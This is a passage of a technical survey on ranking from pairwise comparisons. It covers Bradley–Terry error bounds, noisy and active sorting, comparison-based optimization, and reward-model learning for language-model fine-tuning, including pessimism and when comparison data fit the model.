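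Bong and Rinaldo improved on this by weighting each entry of the Laplacian by p(1 − p). The weighted matrix is the Fisher information matrix, the standard measure of how much one can learn about unknown quantities from data. Their bound depends on the gaps between items that are compared with each other. It also applies to ordinary maximum likelihood, so the researcher does not need to know B.

Suppose that 100 items have evenly spaced scores from −3 to 3 and that each is compared only with the 10 nearest items on either side. The strongest item would beat the weakest 99.8% of the time, but in the pairs that are compared, the stronger item wins at most 65% of the time. The bound of Shah and colleagues contains the factor e^(4B), which is about 163,000 for B = 3. In Bong and Rinaldo's bound, this factor becomes e^(4BW/n), or about 3.3 with W = 10 and n = 100, while the rest of the formula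 stays the same up to a constant. They also simulated such schedules with 100 items and five comparisons per pair, and the way the measured errors grew with the range of scores matched their bound much more closely than the older one.

The older bound is valid but overstates the effect of the range. The two bounds agree when every pair may meet and the range is fixed. The example also assumes that the organiser already knows roughly which items are close in score. Bong and Rinaldo acknowledge this and suggest that such schedules arise naturally when current estimates determine the next pairings, as in online games. An organiser who fixes all the pairs in advance needs another source for this knowledge, such as last season's results.

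Choosing W also involves a trade-off. Contests between close rivals are informative, but a schedule made up only of these resembles the chain. Wider pairings connect the graph better but produce more contests with predictable results.

### Average error and worst-item error

The bounds on total squared error limit how far off the scores are on average, which is not enough to guarantee a correct ranking. For example, two sets of estimates for 100 items can both have an average squared error of 0.01. One is exactly right for 99 items but puts the best item's score too low by 1, so it may drop that item far down the list. The other is off by 0.1 for every item, in either direction, so it can only swap items whose scores are within 0.2 of each other.

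To rank items correctly, a learner therefore needs a small worst-item error, meaning the largest error in any single score. If this error is below half the gap between two items' true scores, the estimated scores put those items in the right order. A small worst-item error also implies a small average error, but the reverse is false. *Spectral MLE* (Chen and Suh, 2015) stressed this difference when most theory, including that for Rank Centrality, dealt with squared error.

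### Finding the top K items

Often only the top of the ranking matters, as when a company wants to shortlist 10 of 100 designs. Chen and Suh asked how many comparisons it takes to identify the top K items exactly, without necessarily putting them in order. The hard part is to separate item K from item K+1, so the answer depends on the gap

Δ = (w_K − w_(K+1)) / w_max,

where w_K is the strength of the item ranked K and w_max is the largest strength. They assumed that the researcher draws the pairs at random, with enough pairs for a connected graph, and that the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest stays bounded as n grows. Under these conditions, the required number of comparisons is on the order of

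n log n / Δ².

Every method fails with substantial probability on some set of strengths with that gap if it has fewer comparisons than a certain constant times this number. Their algorithm almost always succeeds when it has more than a larger constant times this number.

Telling item K from item K+1 is similar to detecting that a coin is biased by a small amount δ, which takes on the order of 1/δ² tosses. If the two items have strengths 1 and 0.9, for example, the better one wins only 52.6% of their contests. The formula includes a factor of n because every item needs its own comparisons. It includes a logarithm because the learner must avoid a serious error on every one of the n items, and the largest of many random errors is bigger than a typical one.

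For 100 items and a gap of 0.1, the formula gives about 46,000 comparisons, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. Halving the gap quadruples the number. A full ranking takes many more comparisons, because every pair of consecutive items must be far enough apart. If the strengths are evenly spaced from 0.5 to 1, each gap is about 0.005, and the same formula gives 18 million.

Chen and Suh's algorithm first estimated all the strengths with a spectral method such as Rank Centrality, which computes them from an eigenvector, and then corrected them one at a time by maximum likelihood. Chen and colleagues proved that Rank Centrality alone reaches the threshold up to a constant factor, as does regularised maximum likelihood alone. For both methods, the largest error in any item's estimated strength, divided by the largest strength, is at most on the order of √(log n / m), where m is the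 average number of comparisons per item. This is smaller than Δ when m is on the order of log n/Δ², and multiplying by the number of items, n, gives the threshold.

The proof must rule out a large error on any one item even when the average error is small. In Rank Centrality, an item's estimated strength depends on those of its opponents. When every pair is compared, an item's error is the sum of a fraction of that same error, a nearly even average of the other items' errors, and noise from the item's own comparisons. The averaging spreads errors across items, so a large error cannot easily build up on one of them.

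To prove this for sparse graphs, Chen and colleagues compared the actual estimate with a hypothetical one that leaves out the randomness in a single item's results. The two are almost the same, but the hypothetical estimate is independent of that randomness, which makes the item's error much easier to bound. They repeated the argument for every item. In simulations with 200 items, the relative worst-item error was indeed not much larger than the relative average error.

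The theorem leaves open how many comparisons are needed when the strengths are widely spread. If κ is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest, the number of comparisons in Chen and colleagues' guarantee grows with κ² for Rank Centrality and κ⁴ for regularised maximum likelihood. They did not expect these factors to be the best possible, and suggested that a learner might first have to screen out the extreme items by a simpler method.

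### Irregular schedules

Real schedules are rarely as even as a random draw, because popular items get more comparisons than obscure ones. Li and colleagues bounded the worst-item error for any connected graph, but their bound includes the ratio between the largest and smallest number of opponents. Giving a popular item even more opponents can therefore weaken the guarantee, even though the learner has more data.

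Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, removed this oddity. For both maximum likelihood and a version of Rank Centrality that weights pairs by their number of comparisons, they proved that the worst-item error is at most a constant times

κ (log n)^(3/2) / √(Nλ₂).

Adding comparisons cannot lower Nλ₂, so it cannot weaken this guarantee. The guarantee applies once Nλ₂ exceeds a constant times κ² log n. In the example with 49,500 comparisons, Nλ₂ is 1,000 when every pair is compared and about 0.5 for the chain. Since log 100 is 4.6, the chain does not meet this condition even if the constant is only 1.

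Han and colleagues obtained a bound for each pair separately. Its main term is √(log n) times the square root of the effective resistance between the two items, with each comparison counted as a one-unit resistor. A second term, (log n)²/(Nλ₂), is the same for all pairs. When the second term is small, the difference between two well-connected items can be estimated accurately even if other parts of the graph are sparse. Neither bound is exact, since both contain logarithmic factors that may be avoidable, but they cover schedules that random-graph theory does not.

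Yang and Ma also considered an adversary who chooses further pairs to compare after seeing the first results. Both estimators keep the same guarantee, with λ₂ and N calculated from the final schedule, as long as the outcomes still follow the Bradley–Terry model. A league that adds matches between its current leaders can therefore compute its final ranking without discarding or reweighting those matches.

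## How many comparisons are needed when the learner chooses each pair

A learner that sees each answer before picking the next pair can skip every comparison whose result it can already infer. If a consistent judge prefers A to B and B to C, the learner doesn't need to ask about A and C. With a judge who never errs, it can rank 100 items using fewer than 600 comparisons instead of all 4,950.

### Sorting with exact answers

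There are 100! possible rankings of 100 items, or about 10^158. Each answer rules out the rankings that disagree with it. No choice of pair can guarantee ruling out more than half of the remaining rankings, so the learner needs at least log₂(100!) comparisons, which rounds up to 525. For n items, this lower limit grows like n log₂ n.

Binary insertion comes close to the limit. The learner keeps a sorted list, compares each new item with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on until only one position is left. Inserting the hundredth item takes at most 7 comparisons, and sorting all 100 takes at most 573.

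A schedule fixed in advance has to include all 4,950 pairs, because any two items might turn out to be neighbours in the ranking, and only a direct comparison can show which of two neighbours ranks higher.

### Answers that are sometimes wrong

Now suppose that each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, even when the learner repeats a question. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, analyse a simple method for settling a single pair: repeat the question until one item leads by a set number of wins. Each extra win in the lead multiplies the odds that the leader is really better by (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.1 this factor is 9, so a lead of three wins gives odds of 729 to one. The better item's lead grows by 1 − 2p per question on average, so a lead of m takes about m/(1 − 2p) questions. The table shows how many questions it takes to settle one pair with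 at most a 1% chance of error.

| Error rate p | 1 − 2p | Lead required | Average number of questions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6 | 15 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 12 | 60 |
| 45% | 0.1 | 23 | 230 |

When 1 − 2p is halved, one item's lead in wins over the other grows half as fast, and the lead must be about twice as large because each win is weaker evidence. Together, these effects roughly quadruple the number of comparisons needed, so that number is on the order of 1/(1 − 2p)².

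The learner could sort 100 items by binary insertion, settling every comparison this way. At p = 0.1, requiring a lead of five wins keeps the chance of any mistake among the 573 comparisons below 1% and takes about 3,600 questions in total. As n grows, each comparison has to become more reliable, so this method needs on the order of n log² n questions.

Repeating every comparison until its answer is reliable is wasteful, because a binary search can recover from wrong answers. If a wrong answer sends an item into the wrong half of the list, later comparisons will keep pushing it towards the edge of that half, so the learner can detect the mistake and back up. Gu and Xu credit Feige, Raghavan, Peleg and Upfal (1994) with the first sorting method that needs only on the order of n log n noisy comparisons. The method inserts items one at a time, using a random walk to search for each position.

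Gu and Xu then found the exact constant. As n grows, the number of comparisons that is both necessary and sufficient for an almost certainly correct ranking approaches

[ 1/I(p) + 1/((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p)) ] · n log₂ n,

where I(p) = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the number of bits of information in one noisy answer. At p = 0.1 an answer carries 0.53 bits instead of one, so the term 1/I(p) is 1.88. The other term, 0.39, is the cost of checking the order of neighbours. Even a learner who already had the correct ranking would need to test each neighbouring pair until the chance of an error there was below about 1/n.

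The total is 2.28. Earlier work had shown only that the constant lay between 1.88 and 6.21. For 100 items the formula gives about 1,500 comparisons, although it is exact only in the limit of large n.

Gu and Xu proved that the two numbers of comparisons must be added, because the same comparisons cannot serve both purposes. They considered an easier problem in which the learner finds out, without using a comparison, when two items belong to the same small group of neighbours. Almost all the information about the ranking is still missing, so the learner still needs the full first number of comparisons between groups. Checking the order within groups then takes additional comparisons.

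Their algorithm has the same structure. It sorts a small random sample of items, uses them as dividers, and places each remaining item between two dividers by a noisy binary search that tolerates occasional mistakes. It then sorts each small group very reliably and moves the few misplaced items. Inserting items one at a time would require every search to be very reliable, which would raise the constant to at least 2.67.

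### When repeating a question doesn't help

A judge may also give the same wrong answer every time. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, showed that the learner then cannot recover the true order of a long list, even by comparing every pair. If two items are neighbours in the true ranking, every other item is either better than both or worse than both, so only the direct comparison can reveal which is better. If p = 0.1, that comparison will be wrong for about 10 of the 99 neighbouring pairs in a list of 100.

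The best the learner can do is choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. *Optimal Sorting with Persistent Comparison Errors* (2018) calls an item's distance from its true position its dislocation. Braverman and Mossel proved that in this ranking, the dislocations almost certainly total on the order of n, and the largest is on the order of log n. The average item is therefore off by a bounded number of places, however long the list. Finding such a ranking takes on the order of n log n comparisons, the same order as when repeating a comparison helps.

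Their method's computing time is a power of n, and the exponent increases steeply as the error rate approaches 50%. Gu and Xu report that Geissmann, Leucci, Liu and Penna later achieved the same orders of dislocation in time proportional to n log n, for error rates below 1/16.

These guarantees assume that errors on different pairs are independent, as does *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (2025). A judge who dislikes one soup because of its colour would violate this assumption, since her errors would all push that soup down the ranking, and comparing it with more soups would reinforce the mistake.

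### Concentrating on the close calls

So far every pair has had the same error rate, but under the Bradley–Terry model an item that is only slightly better wins only slightly more than half the time. The table above implies that settling a 55–45 pair takes about 60 times as many comparisons as settling a 90–10 pair. An adaptive learner can reduce the total by making few comparisons for easy decisions and many for hard ones.

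Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, analysed a method that does this without assuming a score model. They rank items by their average win rate τᵢ, the chance that item i beats a randomly chosen opponent. To find the top k items, the learner repeats three steps:

1. Compare each undecided item with a random opponent.
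2. Update its observed win rate and the margin of error.
3. If the item is now clearly inside or clearly outside the top k, record the decision and stop testing it.

Number the items from best to worst. Up to logarithmic factors, the method needs

Σ 1/(τᵢ − τₖ₊₁)² + Σ 1/(τₖ − τᵢ)²

comparisons, where the first sum covers the top k items and the second covers the rest. An item's cost depends on its own distance from the boundary. With random pairs drawn in advance, by contrast, every item gets about as many comparisons as the closest call requires, for a total on the order of n log n/(τₖ − τₖ₊₁)².

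Suppose we want the top 10 of 100 items whose average win rates are evenly spaced, with a gap g between neighbours. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the non-adaptive formula gives 100/g² comparisons and the adaptive one about 3.2/g², which is about 31 times fewer. Items 10 and 11 account for most of the adaptive comparisons, while an item 20 places from the boundary needs only 1/400 as many as either of them. If g is on the order of 1/n, the totals grow as n² for the adaptive learner and n³ for the non-adaptive one. The adaptive learner loses its advantage only if the top k items all have the same average win rate and the others all share a lower one, because every decision is then equally hard.

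On real data, choosing pairs adaptively could often reduce the number of comparisons needed. Heckel and colleagues studied online surveys in which people chose between pairs of policy proposals, including environmental plans for New York City. From the spread of the average win rates, they concluded that an adaptive survey would have needed far fewer answers. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020) report in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* that, in a 2013 experiment by Xi Chen and colleagues on crowdsourced comparisons, an adaptive method ranked items almost as well as a non-adaptive one with only 3% of the comparisons.

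### What a score model saves

Heckel and colleagues proved that assuming the Bradley–Terry model, despite its few unknowns, reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor when all win rates stay well away from 0 and 1. This holds even if the learner knows the exact curve that turns score differences into win rates. They also showed that a score model can reproduce any achievable set of average win rates, so assuming such a model doesn't rule out the hardest cases. The learner still has to find each item's score, and a small difference between two scores is hard to detect whatever the curve.

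Relying on the model can also be risky. In simulations with 10 items, Heckel and colleagues replaced a fraction of the Bradley–Terry win rates with random numbers. Two algorithms designed for more structured preferences then often picked the wrong item as best, while the model-free method kept working.

The result has an exception when the better item nearly always wins. The problem is then close to ordinary sorting, and sorting-based algorithms can find the best item with on the order of n log n comparisons. The model-free method needs on the order of n² log n because it learns about items only through their average win rates. The top two items both beat almost everyone else, so their averages are nearly equal, even though a single direct comparison would show which is better.

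The same weakness can appear with much noisier answers. Ren and colleagues consider a case in which the better item in every pair wins two-thirds of the time. Among 100 items, the average win rates of the best two differ by only about 0.003, so ranking by averages takes at least on the order of n² comparisons. Their algorithms compare items with a well-chosen reference item instead of random opponents, and need only on the order of n log n. This doesn't contradict Heckel and colleagues, because no Bradley–Terry model gives two-thirds for every pair. If A beats B and B beats C two-thirds of the time, then under the model A beats C 80% of the time.

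The algorithms of Ren and colleagues rely on two assumptions that are weaker than a full score model. The first is that the items have a true order, and that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A beats C at least as often as B does. The second is that A's advantage over C, measured as its win rate minus one half, is at most the sum of A's advantage over B and B's advantage over C. A learner can therefore benefit from assuming a consistent order without assuming a particular curve relating scores to win rates.

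Every method still needs many comparisons to separate near ties, so it may be better not to resolve them. Ren and colleagues also allow the learner to return any k items that would each win at least a share ½ − ε of comparisons against every item left out. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the learner then needs on the order of n log(k/δ)/ε² comparisons in the worst case, however small the true gaps are.

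### Items with known positions

An optician can find the right lens among a vast number of possible prescriptions by asking "better or worse?" only a few times. This works because lenses differ in a few known ways, so each answer also gives information about lenses the patient hasn't tried. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) worked out how much this kind of structure can reduce the number of comparisons needed.

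One model places each item at a known point in a space of d dimensions. For soups, the dimensions might be saltiness and thickness. The person has an ideal point that the learner doesn't know, and prefers whichever item is closer to it. In two dimensions, if the person chooses A over B, the ideal point lies on A's side of the line halfway between them. The lines for all pairs divide the space into regions, and each region corresponds to one ranking.

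The number of possible rankings then grows like n^(2d) instead of n!. For 100 soups in two dimensions there are about 12 million, so the information limit falls from 525 comparisons to 24. In general the limit is about 2d log₂ n.

To get close to this limit, Jamieson and Nowak add the items in random order and ask about a pair only if its dividing line crosses the region where the ideal point could still be. Otherwise, the answer follows from earlier ones. Once the learner has ranked k items, the chance that it needs to ask about any given comparison with the next item is on the order of 1/k². There are k such comparisons, so the next item requires about 1/k questions on average. Adding these up over all the items gives a logarithm, and the total is at most a constant times d log n.

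Choosing pairs at random loses almost all of this advantage. In two dimensions, the region for the true ranking has at least two sides, and the learner has to compare the pair that defines each side. A random half of the 4,950 pairs (2,475 comparisons) has only about a 25% chance of including any two particular pairs, so the ranking will probably remain uncertain.

The d log n result is an average over all the rankings that the positions allow. In two or more dimensions, some arrangements produce a ranking whose region has n − 1 sides, and confirming that ranking takes at least n − 1 comparisons. The result also assumes that the positions are known and that every answer is consistent with them. For judges who repeat the same errors when asked again, Jamieson and Nowak give a version that finds an approximately correct ranking using on the order of d log² n comparisons.

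### Dueling bandits

Sometimes the comparisons themselves affect users, as when a music service offers two songs and records which one the listener picks. Researchers call this problem dueling bandits, after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must decide which slot machines to play while still learning what they pay. A common measure of performance is regret. The regret in each round is the best item's average win rate against the two items shown, minus one half. If the best song would beat the two songs on offer 60% and 70% of the time, the regret for that round is 0.15. Regret is zero only when both items are as good as the best one, so the learner has to stop showing inferior items as soon as it can rule them out. This makes the data poor for other purposes. Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024) note in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*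 that algorithms for finding the top items can be arbitrarily bad at learning the full order.

### Searching a continuous space

If the options are settings of a hearing aid with ten dials, there is no list to sort. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, show how to search such a space for the most preferred point using only exact comparisons. They do not assume a utility function. Instead, they make assumptions about the set of points that are at least as good as the current point x:

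- The preferences are complete and transitive, and x ties only with points on the boundary of this set.
- The set is convex, so a blend of two settings that are at least as good as x is also at least as good as x.
- The boundary is smooth enough that a ball can touch it at x from either side without crossing it.

The learner first looks for the direction in which the settings get worse fastest, which is perpendicular to the boundary at x. Comparing x with a nearby point shows whether a step toward that point is an improvement. The learner repeatedly halves the angle between a step that helps and a step that hurts to find a direction that runs along the boundary. After d − 1 such searches, only one line is perpendicular to all the directions found, and a final comparison shows which way along it is worse.

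The learner can find this direction to within error ε using on the order of d log(d/ε) comparisons, and no method can guarantee that error with fewer than the order of d log(1/ε). With ten dials (d = 10), 100 comparisons are enough to find the direction to within about 6 degrees, if the points compared are close enough together.

The learner then steps in the opposite direction and repeats the process. If the starting point is a distance D from the optimum, on the order of dD²/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms, are enough to reach a setting that the user likes as much as some point within ε of the optimum. This guarantee requires a further condition that keeps the boundary from curving too sharply while the learner is far from the optimum.

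Alternatively, the learner can use each direction to rule out all the settings on the worse side of x. Such cutting-plane methods need about d² log(dR/ε) comparisons, where R is the width of the initial search region, again ignoring some logarithmic factors. With ten dials and an accuracy of one hundredth of the initial distance, they need far fewer comparisons than the step-by-step method, for which dD²/ε² is already 100,000. The step-by-step method is more practical when there are very many dimensions, because keeping track of the remaining region then takes too much memory and computing time.

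The method assumes exact answers, which is demanding because it compares settings that are almost identical. If the error rate stays below some fixed level under 50%, repeating each comparison solves the problem. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the answers approach coin flips as two options become more alike. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, worked out how many comparisons are needed in this case. They assume a utility function exists and estimate its gradient, which gives both the direction and the steepness of the change in utility. Comparisons determine the gradient only up to an unknown positive factor, because the noise sets the unit of utility.

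Their learner compares x with points at a distance h in random directions. The answers are nearly random when h is small, so with N comparisons the variance due to noise is on the order of d²/(Nh²). The systematic error is on the order of h, because the slope can change over that distance. Reaching an error of ε therefore requires h to be about ε and N to be on the order of d²/ε⁴. If the curvature of the utility function also changes gradually, the systematic error falls to the order of h², and d²/ε³ comparisons are enough. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong proved that no method can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor, even when the noise curve is known.

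For ten dials and ε = 0.1, these formulas give one million and 100,000 comparisons respectively for a single gradient, ignoring constant factors. To find a point where no small change would win much more than half the time, their method needs on the order of d²/ε⁶ comparisons, or d²/ε⁵ if the curvature changes gradually. Even the lower figure, 10 million, is more than any hearing-aid user could answer. Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong point out that language models can now imitate human comparisons much more cheaply. Using them would make this many comparisons more affordable, but the method would then learn from a model's imitation of the user's preferences.

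## Learning a scoring function that covers new items

A table with one score per item has no score for an item that nobody has compared yet. This is a minor problem for a chess federation, because a newcomer soon plays some games, but a serious one for the developer of a language model, because almost every prompt and response is new. The solution is to calculate an item's score from its features, so that comparisons between some items also provide information about others. Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons*, mention an extreme case in which comparisons among 80 images were enough to train a neural network with 5.9 million parameters to classify new images well.

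### A comparison as a labelled difference

The simplest scoring function is linear. It describes item y in context x by a list of d numbers, φ(x, y), and computes the score as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y) = θ₁φ₁ + … + θ_dφ_d

The learner now estimates d weights, however many items there are. Suppose a taster's weights are 2 for saltiness and −1 for thickness. A soup with features (0.8, 0.3) scores 1.3 and one with (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.5, so under the Bradley–Terry model the taster prefers the saltier soup 69% of the time. We can make predictions like this for a soup that no one has tasted.

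The win rate depends only on the score gap, θᵀz, where z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) is the difference between the two feature lists. From each comparison, the learner needs only this vector, here (0.3, −0.2), and a label for which item won. Fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the differences, without a constant term. The log-likelihood is still concave, because each gap is a linear function of the weights. A feature with the same value for both items, such as the length of the prompt, cancels out, so comparisons within one context can't reveal its weight.

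If the features are Gaussian, an even simpler method than maximum likelihood works. Kadıoğlu and colleagues subtract the loser's features from the winner's in each comparison, average the differences, and correct for features that vary more than others or vary together. The result points in the direction of θ, but its length also depends on the noise, so the method finds the weights only up to a positive factor, which is enough to rank items. With N items, on the order of dN log³N/ε² random comparisons suffice for an error of ε, as long as N is large enough. Much of the proof handles the dependence between pairs that share an item. Earlier analyses ignored this dependence, so their guarantees held only if each item appeared in a single pair.

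For a language model, the features usually come from the model itself. Removing its last layer leaves a network that turns a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, and θ becomes a new last layer. OpenAI also let the rest of the network change when it trained the reward model for InstructGPT, its 2022 language model. The features then change during training and the likelihood is no longer concave, so most theory assumes fixed features.

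### Accurate only where the data vary

Under that assumption, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bounded the error of maximum likelihood. Write e for the vector of errors in the estimated weights. With probability at least 1 − δ, n comparisons give

√(eᵀVe) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n), where V = (1/n) Σ zzᵀ.

The sum runs over all n comparisons, and V is the covariance matrix of the feature differences. The constant C grows exponentially with the permitted range of scores. Unlike the bound of Kadıoğlu and colleagues, this one doesn't grow with the number of items, because it treats the compared pairs as fixed and only the answers as random.

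The left side is the typical error in the score gap between two compared items. (In a table of scores, V is the graph Laplacian.) The bound therefore limits errors in a feature's weight more tightly when the feature varies a lot within the compared pairs. Suppose 10,000 comparisons involve answers that typically differ by 1 in accuracy but only by 0.01 in humour, and the two features are unrelated. Ignoring C and δ, the right side is √(2/10,000), or about 0.014. The weight of accuracy can then be off by at most 0.014, but the weight of humour can be off by as much as 1.4, because that error hardly changes the prediction for any compared pair.

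### When the policy trusts the fitted reward

A badly estimated weight for humour does no harm if the model only judges equally serious answers. But developers use the reward to train a policy, a rule that chooses a response to each prompt, and the policy may produce a very funny answer unlike any in the data.

Suppose annotators compare responses A and B thousands of times, but compare C with B only once. The true scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood gives it the highest score the learner allows, because it has never lost. The policy then picks C instead of A and loses 2 units of reward. The expected loss is about 0.54, and more comparisons between A and B can't reduce it.

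Zhu and colleagues proved that this can happen with linear scores too. They constructed a problem with four possible responses in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however large the dataset. When they simulated it with 10 to 500 comparisons, the error in the covariance norm (the left side of the bound above) shrank as expected, but the policy did not improve.

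Their remedy is pessimism. The learner considers all the weights compatible with the data according to the error bound, values each policy by the lowest reward any of them gives it, and chooses the policy with the highest value. In the example, we can measure each response by its lead over B. Thousands of comparisons show that A's lead is close to 1, so its pessimistic value might be 0.9. C's single win would still have a 5% chance of happening if its true win rate were only 5%, which corresponds to a lead of −2.9. The pessimistic learner therefore picks A.

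This works in general because of a short chain of inequalities. If the true weights are among the compatible ones, the chosen policy earns at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the pessimistic value of the best policy. The loss is thus at most the gap between what the best policy really earns and its pessimistic value. Zhu and colleagues show that this gap is at most

C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) · √(uᵀV⁻¹u),

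where u is the average feature list of the best policy's responses, minus a reference list that the learner may choose. The second factor is small if the data contain many differences in the direction of u. The data therefore have to cover the responses of the best policy well, but they don't have to cover the bad ones. For problems in which this factor has a known limit, no method can achieve a better worst-case loss by more than a constant factor.

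The reference list can determine whether the penalty is finite. If the only two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), their difference is (0, 1), so the data contain no information about the weight of the first feature. Without a reference, the penalty for this uncertainty would be unlimited, even though the first feature can't affect the choice. Using (1, 0) as the reference removes this penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature list in the data as the reference.

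Their algorithm doesn't apply directly to a reward computed by a full neural network, because the set of networks compatible with the data has no simple description. InstructGPT's developers instead penalised the policy for moving away from the original model, which keeps it close to responses that the comparisons cover. The theorem gives a reason for this penalty but doesn't prove that it works as well as exact pessimism.

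### Rankings of K responses

Annotators for InstructGPT ranked several responses to the same prompt. The usual model for such a K-wise ranking is Plackett–Luce, which applies Luce's choice axiom repeatedly. The person picks a favourite from all the options, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on. If someone chooses coffee 50% of the time, tea 30% and milk 20%, the ranking coffee, tea, milk has probability 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 30%.

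We could fit the weights by maximising the probability of the complete rankings. The InstructGPT paper instead splits each ranking of K items into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treats them as independent Bradley–Terry comparisons. The pairs are not independent, because if A ranks above B and B above C, then A must rank above C. Splitting still leads to the right weights, since under Plackett–Luce each pair's win rate is exactly the Bradley–Terry rate.

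Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge at the rate √(d/n), where n is now the number of rankings. With enough data, fitting complete rankings is more accurate. In simulations with three features and rankings of four or nine responses, it had the smaller error, by a wider margin for nine. Their bound for this method is worse by a factor of K², but they attribute this to a loose proof. Pessimism is still necessary, because a ranking of two responses is a pairwise comparison.

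### Predicting choices versus recovering weights

A learner can predict new comparisons perfectly without determining the relative weights. Suppose every question compares two hotels, one both cheaper and cleaner than the other. Anyone who values both qualities will choose that hotel, whether cheapness makes up 90% of the total weight or 10%. The learner will predict every further pair of this kind correctly, but these comparisons can't show which hotel the person would choose if the cheaper one were dirtier.

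*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses this construction to prove that no learner can always recover the weights from pairs it did not choose, even if every answer is correct. Predicting the answers is much easier. If new pairs come from the same source as the old ones and the answers are noiseless, about (d + log(1/δ))/ε comparisons are enough to predict all but a fraction ε of the new answers correctly, with probability at least 1 − δ. With ten features and a 1% error rate, that is roughly 1,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

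Noise changes both results, in opposite directions. It makes prediction harder because the source might supply only near ties. The answers are then almost random, and the number of comparisons needed to work out which item is really better can grow exponentially in 1/ε. Ge and colleagues show that this worst case disappears if the feature differences are well spread out and the noise follows the Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model.

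Recovering the weights, on the other hand, can become easier. Suppose one hotel scores 1 point higher on cheapness and 0.5 higher on cleanliness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 chooses it 70% of the time, and someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 only 66% of the time. A long record of such choices would reveal the weights, even though the person never had to trade one feature for the other. This is how the theorem of Zhu and colleagues can guarantee accurate weights if the differences vary enough in every direction. But the weights are inferred entirely from how often the person mistakenly chooses the worse hotel, so the estimate is only as reliable as the assumed noise curve.

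A learner that can design its own pairs doesn't need this assumption. It can ask whether the person prefers a hotel that is cheaper by 1 or one that is cleaner by 1, and the answer shows which feature has a weight above 0.5. If that feature is cheapness, the next question can compare a hotel that is cheaper by only a third with one that is still cleaner by 1, and the answer shows whether the weight of cheapness is above 0.75. Seven such questions determine both weights to within 0.004. With d features and exact answers, Ge and colleagues' method needs on the order of d log(√d/ε) questions to find all the weights to within ε.

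If the answers are noisy, the learner can repeat each question and take the majority answer. But as its estimate approaches the true weights, the items it compares become nearly tied. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the method then needs on the order of d/ε² repetitions per question, ignoring logarithms, which removes most of the advantage of halving the interval. The method also assumes that the learner can construct an item with any desired features. This is easy for a made-up hotel, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it is a challenge for language models.

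A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs can therefore be misleading. High accuracy shows that the model judges well the kind of responses that annotators compared. A policy that maximises the reward can produce other kinds of responses, and its performance then depends on weights that the comparisons may never have tested.

### When comparison data fit the Bradley–Terry model

The results of Zhu and colleagues assume that some scoring function generates the data through the Bradley–Terry model. Pukdee and colleagues start instead from the data, a distribution P over triplets of context, winner and loser. The win rate of y over y′ in context x is then simply the share of their comparisons that y wins:

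ω(y beats y′) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y))

These win rates fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly when there is a positive function h such that

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

for every pair that occurs in the data. The left side is the odds that y wins, so this condition just restates the model with h as the strength. Its use is that it leads to a condition on how the data arise. Suppose that, in each context, the winner comes from one distribution p₊ and the loser independently from another, p₋. The odds are then p₊(y)p₋(y′) / (p₊(y′)p₋(y)), which has the required form with h = p₊/p₋. The score is therefore log(p₊/p₋).

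Developers can create such data deliberately, by drawing winners from a strong text generator and losers from a weak one. In this example there are only three possible responses:

| Response | Strong generator | Weak generator | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| C | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |

A appears as the winner over B with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and B as the winner over A with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. A therefore wins 75% of their comparisons, which equals 3/(3 + 1). The fit is perfect, but the score only measures how much more often the strong generator writes a response than the weak one. If the strong generator uses longer sentences, the score will favour long sentences, whether or not people prefer them.

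Independence between winners and losers guarantees a good fit, but a Bradley–Terry model can also fit well without it. Suppose that annotators compare only A with B and C with D. The winner then determines the loser, so the two are as dependent as they can be, yet the model fits any win rates for these two pairs. Pukdee and colleagues prove a weaker converse, that whenever the win rates fit the model, some other dataset with independent winners and losers has the same win rates. They recommend treating strong dependence as a warning sign, for instance when someone produces the winner by editing the loser. Such dependence is a reason to check the fit, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong.

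### What training finds when the model is wrong

If no scoring function matches the win rates, training finds the one that comes closest, in a sense that Pukdee and colleagues make exact. Consider one pair with true win rate ω and modelled win rate q. Its average contribution to the training loss is

−ω log q − (1 − ω) log(1 − q).

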